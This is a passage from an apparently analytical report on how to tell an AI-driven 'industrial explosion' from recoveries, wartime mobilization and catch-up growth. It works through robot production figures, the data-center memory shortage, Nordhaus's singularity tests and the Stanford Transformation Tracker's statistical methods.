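| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 7 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 5 million |

At this rate, humanoid production quadruples in a year while production of robot arms rises 9%, yet each adds about 50,000 units. If both trends continued, humanoids would overtake arms in less than three years, and manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation highly speculative. A few good customers are enough to raise production from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work.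 Denain and Rivière still count the trend as some evidence, since makers have hardly begun to invest in automated lines.

The supply of parts would limit humanoid production sooner. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid uses six of this type, so today's supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. At its current pace of growth, humanoid production would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

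If humanoid makers took reducers from other robot makers and total reducer output hardly grew, this would be a boom in one product. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, but suppliers could achieve that with ordinary factories and more workers. An industrial explosion would require reducer output to keep multiplying while the human hours needed to make each reducer fell, and production of steel and grinding machines to keep up.

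Their most useful result for judging whether an explosion is under way is their estimate of how fast robot production could grow without robots building robots, an effect they mostly set aside. If robots suddenly became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027, they think production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030, 300 to 600 times the 2025 figure, with people in charge of everything. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 very large factories, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Because hiring and ordinary investment could increase robot production a hundredfold, growth in robot production alone, however fast, can't prove that an explosion has begun.

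### What the robot federation's figures show

The established robot industry is growing much more slowly. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and the number in use rose 9% to 5 million. The federation forecasts that installations will grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. At that rate, they would take ten years to double.

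Nearly all of the growth in industrial robot installations in 2025 came from China, where they rose 20% to 354,000. Installations in the rest of the world were flat, at roughly 246,000. American installations rose 12%, but Germany's fell 8% and Japan's fell 19%. Industrial robots seem to be spreading where a government promotes them and factories are expanding.

IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) ranks South Korea first in robots per worker, with 1,066 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, seven times the world average of 152. If having robots led to building more of them, the countries with the most per worker might be expected to add them fastest, but Korean factories have installed about 31,000 a year since 2019, and the number fell by 1% in 2025. Today's robots do a limited range of jobs, and once a country has automated most of those, it mainly buys replacements. More capable robots could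 change this, so a sudden rise in Korean installations would be worth investigating.

One Chinese figure fits an industrial explosion better. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the metal and machinery industry installed 78,700 robots in 2025, up 44%. That rise was about 40% of the country's total increase. The industry includes factories that make parts and equipment for other factories, but it also includes firms that make ordinary metal goods, and subsidies or delayed orders could explain a single year's jump. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow only 5% to 10% a year through 2029. Anyone judging this should check whether Chinese output of machine tools rises faster than the human hours that go into making them.

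### The AI data-center boom

AI companies are buying chips, buildings and power equipment on a scale that affects national statistics. Suppose spending on data centers in a $30 trillion economy rises by $300 billion in one year. The increase is 1% of GDP, so if the economy grows 2%, it could account for half of all growth. If the rest of the economy slows and total growth is 1.25%, it could account for 80%. Imports reduce these shares, because statisticians subtract foreign-made chips and servers when they calculate GDP.

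An industry can therefore account for a large share of growth because everything else is growing slowly. Investment's share of GDP is harder to misread. In this example it would rise from 18% to about 19%, compared with 40% to 50% in Binder's model of an early industrial explosion.

The boom leaves fewer memory chips for other industries. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of both phones and personal computers to fall about 14% that year and to fall again in 2027. It expects the number of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

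At those prices and quantities, buyers would spend 11% more on phones in 2026 but get 14% fewer. Anyone who tracked electronics in dollars would record growth even though the industry was producing less. This is what economists call crowding out, in which one buyer's demand raises prices until others buy less.

The boom has also reached robot makers, but unevenly. The Japan Robot Association's quarterly statistics, *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026), show that the value of members' production rose 26% from a year earlier, to a record, while the number of robots they made rose only 8%. Orders rose 36% by number, much faster than output. Exports of machines that place components on circuit boards rose 42% by value and accounted for more than 60% of the growth in total shipments. Exports of welding robots, which factories use to make cars and heavy equipment, rose just 2% by number.

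A boom in electronics would produce that pattern. JARA lists AI investment, worldwide demand for automation and government policies among the things that should support the market. So far the extra demand is helping electronics makers much more than machinery makers.

### When crowding out could be the start of an explosion

But shortages do not rule out an industrial explosion, because the early price rises that Binder expects could also make phones and cars scarcer. An observer in 2026 who saw only the memory shortage could not tell whether an industrial explosion or a boom in one industry was under way.

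The difference should appear when the shortage ends. In this invented example, memory production starts at 100 units a year:

| | Before | During the shortage | After a boom | After an explosion takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for AI | 30 | 60 | 35 | 200 |
| Memory for phones and computers | 70 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Total production | 100 | 110 | 115 | 290 |

Phone makers eventually get enough memory chips again after an AI boom and in an industrial explosion. After a boom, this happens because AI companies order less memory, whereas in an explosion it happens while their orders are still rising, because memory production has multiplied. A recovery in phone output therefore does little to distinguish the two unless one also checks AI companies' memory orders.

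Multiplying memory production requires new chip factories, which need machine tools, steel, transformers and electricity, so growth should spread to these industries within a few years. Data centers could use all the extra electricity, so turbine and transformer output would be more informative than electricity generation, provided that output kept growing after data-center orders leveled off. Fanuc's record orders and the Chinese machinery industry's robots hint that growth could be spreading, but orders for machines are weaker evidence than the machines that factories later make.

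Even growth across all these industries could come from hiring, so it would still be necessary to count the hours of human work needed to build and equip each new plant. If the tenth memory factory took as many hours as the first, the expansion would still depend on people as much as before. If it took a tenth as many, and the same was true of the machine-tool plants and power stations that supplied it, machines would have taken over work that Fanuc's machines have not, although they have run unattended at night for more than forty years.

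## Telling it apart from recoveries, wartime mobilization and catch-up growth

Whole economies have also grown very fast while people did most of the work. After a slump, firms restart idle factories. In a war, governments switch car plants to making tanks and bring millions of people into industry. Poorer countries adopt methods that richer ones already use. Each of these has pushed growth past at least one proposed threshold for explosive growth.

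### Recoveries from a slump

In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, decides when recessions begin and end. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee considers how deep a decline is, how widely it spreads through the economy and how long it lasts. A decline has to meet each criterion to some degree to count as a recession, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The committee counted the decline that began in February 2020 as a recession, even though it lasted only two months, because it was so deep and widespread.

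A steep, widespread rise is not enough evidence of an industrial explosion if it is short, because a rebound can be as steep and widespread as the slump before it. According to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020), 21 of 22 American industry groups contributed to growth in the third quarter of 2020. The headline growth rate was 33.4%, above Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth.

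The economy had in fact grown 7.5% that quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) usually reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, the growth that would result if the same pace continued for four quarters, which here is about 34% (1.075⁴ ≈ 1.34). The quarter followed a 9.0% fall, and GDP was still 3.4% below its level at the end of 2019. It was 2.8% lower than in the same quarter a year earlier, according to EconoFact's *Is there a single value of GDP growth* (2021). BEA warns that annual rates can mislead for volatile series, and it doesn't use them for monthly figures.

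The deeper a slump, the more percentages exaggerate the rebound. Undoing a 10% fall takes a rise of about 11%, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget noted in *GDP Did Not Just Increase 33%*, but undoing a 97% fall takes a 33-fold rise. American motor vehicle output fell 97.3% in April 2020 and then rose by almost 1,300% in May, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2020). With February's output set to 100, output was 62 in March, 2 in April, 23 in May and 73 in June.

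The quickest way to recognize a recovery is to compare output with capacity. The US Federal Reserve estimates capacity as the greatest output that factories could sustain on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough materials. Capacity utilization is output divided by capacity. In April 2020, factory output was 18% lower than a year earlier even though capacity had risen 1.2%, and the Federal Reserve reported the lowest utilization since its records began in 1948. The table uses its revised figures from October 2020.

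| American manufacturing | April 2020 | September 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (2012 = 100) | 83.9 | 98.3 | +17% |
| Capacity utilization | 60.1% | 70.5% | +17% |
| Capacity (output ÷ utilization) | 139.6 | 139.4 | None |

Output rose 17% in five months because firms reopened plants they already had. Manufacturing grew at an annual rate of 53.7% in the third quarter, but in September it was still 6.4% below its February level.

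Idle capacity can explain only a limited amount of growth. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) reports that American factories ran at 75.9% of capacity in September 2026, and that the rate has exceeded 90% only in wartime. Going from 75.9% to 90% would raise output by 19%. Any further growth would require more capacity, and capacity had grown by only 1.0% in the previous year.

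The deeper the slump, the more output can grow just by recovering. American steel output more than tripled between 1932, the bottom of the Depression, and 1937, but it was still about a tenth below its 1929 level. A judge who sees output triple within five years therefore has to look for an earlier peak, which may be much more than five years back.

Capacity figures have weaknesses too. The Federal Reserve estimates capacity once a year, mostly from a survey of plants, and fills in the months between, so a sudden build-out might take a while to appear. The estimates also assume a realistic work schedule, so if robots let a plant run all night, its capacity rises even if it adds no other machines. Observers should therefore also check deliveries of new equipment.

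### Wartime mobilization

War production has doubled faster than almost anything in peacetime. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output of several products grew before and after a sudden jump in demand. Each multiplier is one year's production divided by the previous year's. The last column converts the multiplier after the jump to a doubling time.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after |
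|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

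The first four doubled faster than the economy in Binder's main result, which takes 1.2 years to double. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build.

*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) reports that American industrial output as a whole tripled between 1939 and 1944, while the country's total output rose 52%. That just meets the growth rate required by the definition of an industrial explosion, but the case would still not qualify because electricity generation must also double. American generation rose by only about three-quarters over those years, and steel output by about 70%.

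The growth came partly from plants that had been making something else. Americans bought an average of 3.3 million new cars a year from 1935 to 1941, but fewer than 223,000 in 1942 and 139 in 1943, according to San Jose State University. The industry made 2.6 million military trucks and more than 49,000 tanks instead. But the historian Christopher Tassava writes that carmakers converted fully only in 1942 and did not add much to aircraft production until 1943.

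The government also built new plants. Field (2025) calculates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that the government's factories and equipment were worth about 8% as much as those of private manufacturers in 1941 and about 50% as much by 1944. Because capacity grew, comparing it with utilization would not have distinguished the mobilization from an industrial explosion.

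People staffed those plants. At the end of 1941, after two years of foreign war orders, five million Americans were still unemployed. Others moved into factories from farms and service jobs, or came out of school, retirement or housework, according to the National Park Service's *Mobilizing A Nation For War*. Consumers gave up cars and nylon stockings, but their total spending rose, which Gropman says happened in no other country at war. The United States could increase both war production and consumer spending because it was still recovering from the Depression.

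US manufacturing became less efficient during the Second World War, even as it added workers and machines. Total factor productivity, which measures output per combined unit of labor and capital, fell 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, according to Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. Field blames the abrupt switch to unfamiliar products, along with shortages, hoarding and interrupted production. Workers learned to make each type of plane or tank more cheaply, but most of what they learned was of little use once the country stopped making those products.

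A fall in total factor productivity would not rule out an industrial explosion, since Binder's main calculation assumes that technology doesn't improve. Output per hour of human work is a better test, because it would have to rise steeply in an industrial explosion. It hardly grew in American manufacturing between 1941 and 1948, although capital grew by almost 7% a year.

Wartime statistics also show how a production index can go wrong. Field points out that by 1944 more than half of the Federal Reserve's index was based on hours worked, which statisticians multiplied by optimistic guesses about productivity. The Federal Reserve says it still based 44% of the index, by value, on production workers' hours in 2024.

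In an industrial explosion, the error would probably go the other way and understate output. Suppose robots let a factory double its output with half the human hours. Statisticians who still converted hours to output at the old rate would record a 50% fall until better annual data arrived. Anyone judging whether an explosion is under way should therefore use the parts of the index that come from physical counts, such as tons of steel.

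Even physical counts are hard to interpret when the product changes. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the earlier B-24, and flew farther with a heavier load. A plant that went from making 100 B-24s a month to 50 B-29s would have made half as many planes, but their total price would have been about 50% higher. Nobody could say how much of the higher price per plane reflected a better plane, because the government was the only buyer.

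Wartime production dropped sharply when the orders stopped, but such a drop can distinguish a mobilization from self-reinforcing growth only after the mobilization has ended. During a war, an observer can check whether the output is being used to expand production. A mobilization that turns most of its steel into weapons is not reinvesting that steel. But a government that expected a long arms race might put most of its output into machine tools and power stations first. If machines also did most of the building, the mobilization would be an industrial explosion too.

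### Catch-up growth

Catch-up economies have sustained fast industrial growth for much longer than any war economy. The figures below are approximate and come from official statistics. The South Korean figure covers only manufacturing, while the others also include industries such as mining.

| Country and decade | Rise in industrial output | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1990–2000 | 3.6-fold | 14% |
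| Japan, 1960–1970 | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| South Korea, 1970–1980 | 4-fold | 15% |

All three countries exceeded a three-fold rise in ten years, the lower end of the range in the Manifold question, without self-reproducing machines. Soviet officials claimed an even faster rise, more than four-fold between 1928 and 1937, but Western economists who recalculated it got much lower figures, some below three-fold. None of the averages in the table is close to the 24.6% a year needed to triple in five years.

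Single products have come closer to the required growth. China's steel output rose 2.8-fold, from about 128 million tons in 2000 to 356 million in 2005, and its electricity generation almost doubled between 2002 and 2007. The definition requires half of a list of goods to triple, which is much harder, but China might have met both growth conditions if it had grown somewhat faster. In that case, the definition would have excluded China only because it also requires machines to do most of the work.

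In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), the economist Alwyn Young broke down South Korea's growth outside agriculture by cause. From 1966 to 1990, output grew by about 10% a year. More equipment and buildings contributed a little over four percentage points, and so did more and better-educated workers. Everything else, including better methods, contributed less than two. South Korea grew mainly by saving a great deal and moving people into modern jobs, which it could do only once.

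This kind of accounting treats a machine the same way wherever it was built, so it can't show whether a country's own machines are multiplying, but trade figures can. Suppose a country installs $100 billion of machinery one year and $300 billion five years later, and imports 60% of it both times. Its industry has expanded quickly, but foreign factories and their workers made most of the machines.

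China in the 1990s presents a more serious problem. Official figures, which are not very reliable, show no more factory workers in 2000 than in 1990, although industrial output rose 3.6-fold. Under the rule suggested earlier for auditing human hours, machines would seem to have taken over 72% of the work. Mostly, though, modern plants replaced outdated ones, and inefficient state factories laid off workers they had never needed. Richer countries had used most of the new methods for decades.

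The audit's baseline should therefore be the best method in use anywhere, not the country's own earlier method. If a Chinese factory needed 100 human hours to make a machine in 1990 and a Japanese one needed 30, a fall to 35 hours in China would be catch-up. A fall to 10 would mean that someone had automated work that people still did in the world's best factories.

### Tests that separate them

The table applies four tests to one example of each kind of growth.

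| Test | American rebound, 2020 | American mobilization, 1939–1944 | China, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises well above its earlier peak | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human hours per unit fall well below the best existing method | No | No | No |
| Output grows without a matching rise in imported machinery | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Growth continues for longer than one business cycle | No | No | Yes |

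Only the test of human hours rules out all three explanations (recovery, wartime mobilization and catch-up growth), but it is the hardest to carry out. The other tests are worth doing first because their data are already public.

The last test takes too long to be a requirement. Since 1945, a full American business cycle has lasted about 75 months on average, according to the NBER, and the expansion that ended in February 2020 lasted 128 months. The NBER's committee also announces turning points months late, because it waits until it is confident.

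A faster version of this test is to check whether output keeps growing once factories are busy. If capacity utilization has been flat at a high level for a year or two and output is still growing by 30% a year, firms must be adding capacity at about that rate. That would rule out a recovery, but not a mobilization or catch-up growth.

### When catch-up and automation coincide

China is going through catch-up growth and automation at the same time. Much of the country is still less productive than the richest economies, while its factories install more than half of the world's new industrial robots. If an industrial explosion began there, its first years would overlap with ordinary catch-up growth, and both would raise output, robot use and electricity generation.

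Some of the usual signs are less useful in China. In Binder's model, investment rises to 40% or 50% of output early in an industrial explosion, but China has invested more than 40% of its GDP in most years since the mid-2000s, much of it in housing and infrastructure. Construction speed is also a poor sign, because Chinese crews already build factories quickly without robots that could do their work. Denain and Rivière put the usual time to build a factory in China at 10 to 12 months, and the fastest at 6 to 9, compared with two years or more in most Western countries.

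Robot production figures can also mislead. Suppose Chinese factories install 20% more robots in a year, and domestic makers raise their share of those sales from 50% to 57%. Domestic production for the home market then rises 37%, but almost half of that increase comes from replacing foreign robots. Replacing imports would also help China pass the third test, without any change in how much work people do. Tracking the number of robots installed, wherever they were made, and the human hours that went into making each one avoids this problem.

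An analyst can use those hours to estimate how much of the growth comes from each source. In this invented example, the best foreign factories initially need 60 human hours per robot, counting the whole supply chain.

| Chinese robot production | Start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Robots made in a year | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Human hours per robot | 100 | 30 |
| Total human hours | 1 million | 1.2 million |

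The four-fold rise in output is the product of three changes. People work 1.2 times as many hours. Catching up with the best foreign factories multiplies output per hour by 100/60, or 1.67, and automation that no factory had at the start multiplies it by 60/30, or 2. The case is borderline because people do 30% of the work when compared with China's own earlier methods, but half of it when compared with the best foreign methods.

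Catch-up growth is easier to rule out in industries where China already leads, such as solar panels and batteries. Chinese firms there have few better methods left to copy, so a steep fall in human hours per unit would have to come from something new. In industries where China is still behind, such as the most advanced chips, the same fall would be much weaker evidence because it could come from copying.

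The baseline for comparison should stay fixed at the best methods from before the growth began. If one country built factories that could reproduce themselves, others would buy or copy them, and their growth would look like catch-up with the leader. A comparison with the leader's latest factories would show no new automation in those countries, even as the industrial explosion spread to them.

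## Testing national statistics for a break

Counting the human hours in a supply chain takes months, but national statistics are free and come out every month or quarter. Economists have therefore tried to work out which official figures would change if machines were taking over production, and how large a change would be unlikely to happen by chance.

### What Nordhaus looked for

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) uses "economic singularity" to mean a boundary after which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth rise rapidly. The exact figures below come from an earlier draft (Nordhaus 2017), which dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year.

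Most of his tests come from a model with two inputs, labor and fast-improving information capital, such as computers and software. Output grows at roughly

g = α·c + (1 − α)·n,

where c is the growth of capital after adjusting for quality, n is the growth of labor, and α is capital's share of income. Because labor grows slowly, growth can take off only if α rises toward 1. In the model, it does so if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls toward zero, and even spectacular improvements in computers eventually stop mattering.

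| Question | Why it matters | Result in the 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution above 1? | If not, labor limits growth | Ambiguous: estimates are close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Growth speeds up as α rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | It should approach 100% | Positive: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
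| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Better machines should accumulate faster than output grows | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | It should eventually make up nearly all capital | Positive, but more than a century from the singularity |
| Are statisticians missing productivity gains? | Unrecorded improvements in computers should raise productivity in the industries that use them | Negative: no broad rise in those industries |

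The elasticity result depends on which studies one trusts. The value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use would make it clearly negative.

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward goods that were quickly getting cheaper, which would raise overall growth. Using American data on 89 types of consumption since 1929, he found a slight shift the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

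He concluded tentatively that the singularity was not near. He dated it by extending the rise in capital's share in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share passes 80%. At a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year, that would happen around 2100. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share left for everything else, 47.3%, would take another 70 years to reach 80% at the same pace, so the date has hardly changed.

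The straight-line extrapolation is a poor guide if an explosion begins in the meantime, because faster growth in machines would raise capital's share faster. In a model with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, the ratio of capital's share to labor's, α/(1 − α), grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of quality-adjusted capital per worker. That multiplier is one fifth with the elasticity of 1.25 that Nordhaus used in his simulation. If this capital grew at a continuous rate of 0.15 a year, capital's share would rise from 47.3% to 80% in about 50 years. At Binder's rate of 0.59, the rise would take just under 13 years, so the national capital share would still be a slow way to detect an explosion.

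In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly recent data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change built in. He still counted the results as evidence against a singularity soon, and thought economic arguments of this kind would put the probability of one before 2100 below 50%.

### How the Transformation Tracker works

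In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the Takeoff Tracker, a regularly updated set of tests based on this paper, and soon renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The lab kept three of the six indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes it regularly.

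It dropped the ratio of capital to output because an explosion could move the ratio either way. Machines might pile up before automation had spread far enough to raise output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each machine would produce more because it no longer sat idle for lack of workers, and the ratio would fall. Factories that grew as fast as Binder's would need much less capital per dollar of output than today's economy has, so a falling ratio, which counted against a singularity in the 2017 draft, could be a sign of one.

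The lab added output growth, real interest rates, energy use, electricity generation and two network-adjusted capital shares, which trace payments to capital through the supply chain. It included interest rates because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. More productive machines would also raise the return on capital.

To decide whether an indicator is unusually high, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares it with thousands of imaginary histories in which nothing changed:

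1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It also estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last, since a good year often follows another good year.
2. It uses those estimates to generate an artificial history, then fits the trend again to that history. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the original trend was.
3. From each artificial history, it simulates values for the years after 2019. These vary around the trend's value in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year.
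4. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. An indicator at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. At or below the 20th percentile it counts as contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

If electricity generation grew 2.4% over the past year and 85% of the simulated averages were lower, the lab would rate the evidence mild. Before running the simulations, the lab converts each share s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), so that a simulated share cannot exceed 100%.

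### The reading of July 2026

The latest ratings date from July 1, 2026.

| Indicator | What the lab observed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Long upward trend continues | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Long upward trend continues | Strong |
| Ten-year real interest rate | High, but not decisively unusual | Mild |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Back to the level of the early 2000s | Mild |
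| Software as a share of software and research | Rising since the pandemic | Mild |
| Growth in electricity generation | Slightly above average | Mild |
| Output growth | Near its average | Neutral |
| Growth in total factor productivity | No break | Neutral |
| Growth in labor productivity | No break | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Flat or falling slightly | Neutral |
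| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | Flat, below its earlier peak | Neutral |
| Growth in energy consumption | Near its average | Neutral |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Its previous reading, for May, in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), had two strong, three mild and seven neutral ratings. Since then, only the interest rate rating has changed, from neutral to mild. The lab's description of the interest rate stayed the same, so the rate had probably only just crossed the 80th percentile.

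The neutral ratings are more informative than the others about an industrial explosion. Three of the six positive ratings concern software, research and information equipment, which would also rise if AI transformed office work but not factories. The two supply-chain capital shares, both rated neutral, come closest to measuring whether machines can make machines.

Later figures were also ordinary. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, put real GDP growth at 2.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, in line with the San Francisco Fed's trend estimate of 2%. Labor productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest since 2020, but only 2.4% over the full year, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947.

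Manufacturing showed even less sign of an explosion. Output per hour in American factories fell 0.1% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and has grown only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019. If machines were taking over machine-making on a large scale in the United States, output per hour should be rising steeply.

### How easily the tracker could raise a false alarm

If nothing had changed and the twelve indicators were independent, each would have a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so on average 2.4 would reach it. The lab found that six did. Under those assumptions, six or more would reach it only about 2% of the time, which seems like good evidence that something has changed.

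But the indicators are not independent. Strong output growth usually raises labor productivity, and a software boom affects several of the capital measures at once. As an extreme case, suppose the twelve indicators formed four groups of three, and the indicators in each group always passed or failed together. Six or more indicators would then pass whenever two or more groups did, which would happen 18% of the time.

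The lab's treatment of old trends matters even more. A share that was 30% in 1997 and rose by 0.4 percentage points every year would be 35.2% in 2010 and 41.6% in 2026. The simulated values vary around the 2010 figure, so their 95th percentile might be 39%. The share would have passed that level in 2020 and would still count as strong evidence in 2026, even though its trend had not changed.

Both strong ratings went to indicators whose long upward trends continued. The lab chose this method because it counts the persistence of such trends as evidence. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the transformation may have begun gradually with the first computers, but the method is much less useful for finding a break. Of the other ten indicators, four passed the 80th percentile. Even if the ten were independent, four or more would do so by chance 12% of the time.

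The same method makes some real changes harder to see. If productivity growth had been drifting down for years and then jumped back to its 2010 level, the lab would still call the result neutral. An analyst can avoid both problems by running each test twice, once against the flat path and once against a continuation of the old trend. An industrial explosion should eventually show up in both tests.

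Each monthly update is another chance for a false alarm. If an indicator has a 5% chance of a strong rating each year, and the years are independent, it has a 40% chance of at least one in ten years. A judge should therefore decide in advance how many strong ratings are needed and how long they must last.

Some indicators can also change for other obvious reasons. In the standard model used earlier to estimate consumption, the real interest rate is ρ + ηg. With η at 1.5, investors who were sure that consumption would grow 10% a year for ten years instead of 2% would demand a rate 12 percentage points higher. A one-in-ten chance of such growth might add roughly one point. But large government deficits or tighter monetary policy could do the same, so a modest rise in rates is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI. Similarly, a shortage of memory chips could raise information equipment's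 share of the capital stock even if firms installed no extra computers, because the government values that stock at current prices.

All twelve indicators are American, so an industrial explosion could begin in China while every one of them stayed neutral.

### How long economists take to recognize a break

Economists have more experience judging whether productivity growth has moved to a higher trend, which is a smaller version of this problem. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) describes a regime-switching model, which assumes that the economy alternates between slow and fast states. The model estimates trend productivity growth in each state (1.3% and 3.0% a year) and the probability that the economy is currently in the fast one.

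A simplified version of the test shows why detecting a break takes time. Suppose quarterly growth, expressed at an annual rate, varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an economist initially gives the fast state a 20% probability. One quarter of 4.9% growth is 1.7 times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one, so it raises that probability only to 30%. If growth averaged 3.0%, raising the probability from 20% to 90% would typically take more than five years.

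The real model, developed by Kahn and Rich, detects a change in trend faster because it also includes wages and consumption, which have tended to follow the same long-run trend as productivity. They found that productivity data alone could not reliably identify such a change. With the extra data, the model would have detected the speedup of 1997 and the slowdown of 2005 within about two years. It has also given false signals, mostly around recessions.

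If owners reinvested most of the extra output from an industrial explosion, productivity would rise while consumption and perhaps wages lagged behind, and this model might misclassify the rise as temporary. To detect an explosion, the model should replace consumption with something that would grow along with the factories, such as investment in machinery.

The result can also depend on the productivity measure. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports a 57% probability that the economy was in the fast-growth state at the end of 2025 using labor productivity, but only 21% using total factor productivity. Firms had been giving workers more equipment, which raises labor productivity but not total factor productivity. The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, shortly before the computer boom became clear in the data, so the gap doesn't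 rule out a coming speedup.

Statisticians also revise the data. The Cleveland model pointed to slow growth until late 2024, when the government revised its accounts back to 2018. The revision added only 0.21 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and more to wages and consumption, but the probability of the fast state rose to 41%. In 2026 the first estimate of third-quarter productivity growth was 3.6%, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and a month later it was 4.9%. Even so, Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that economists change their minds about the current trend mainly because of the growth that comes afterward, rather than because of revisions.

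These delays matter less for explosive growth because it would far exceed the usual noise. With the same variation as in the simplified example, a quarter with 20% growth would be millions of times as likely in an economy with a 20% trend as in one with a 2% trend. A rebound like that of 2020 could still produce one such quarter, but not several years of them.

*Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy 2026) compares the acceleration of British growth with how much growth normally varied from year to year. British income per person grew about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, a roughly 15-fold acceleration. Yearly growth varied so much in the early period that single years at ten times the long-run average were fairly common. An acceleration of the same size relative to normal yearly variation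 would today bring growth in the leading economies to only about 2.8%. An economist could easily miss that increase for years, but not growth of 20% or 30%.

### How long national totals could stay normal

The longer delay occurs because the automated sector starts small. Suppose it produces 0.1% of GDP and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows 2% a year.

| Year | Automated sector at year's end (original economy = 100) | Growth of the whole economy that year |
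|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| 6 | 6.4 | 4.8% |
| 7 | 12.8 | 7.3% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 11.8% |
| 10 | 102.4 | 31.4% |

In the first year the sector adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth, less than a routine revision might add. Growth in the fifth year is no higher than in an ordinary good year, and it doesn't pass Davidson's 30% threshold until the tenth year, when the automated sector becomes as large as the whole original economy. If economists took two years to recognize the unusual growth that starts in the sixth year, the sector would by then be only three doublings from that size.

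At Binder's figure of 1.2 years per doubling, the sector would take twelve years rather than ten to become visible in GDP. If it started at a tenth of the size, it would need another 3.3 doublings, and falling machine prices would delay it further.

Neutral ratings for output and productivity are therefore good evidence that automated factories do not yet make up a large part of the American economy, but weak evidence about whether a small group of them has started to multiply.

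### Which series would move sooner

The same sector would be much easier to see in the statistics for its own industry. Suppose it makes only machinery, and machinery production accounts for 1% of GDP. In the first year, it would add 10 percentage points to the growth of machinery output but only 0.1 points to GDP growth. By the end of the fifth year, machinery output would have roughly quadrupled, while GDP growth would still be only 3.4%.

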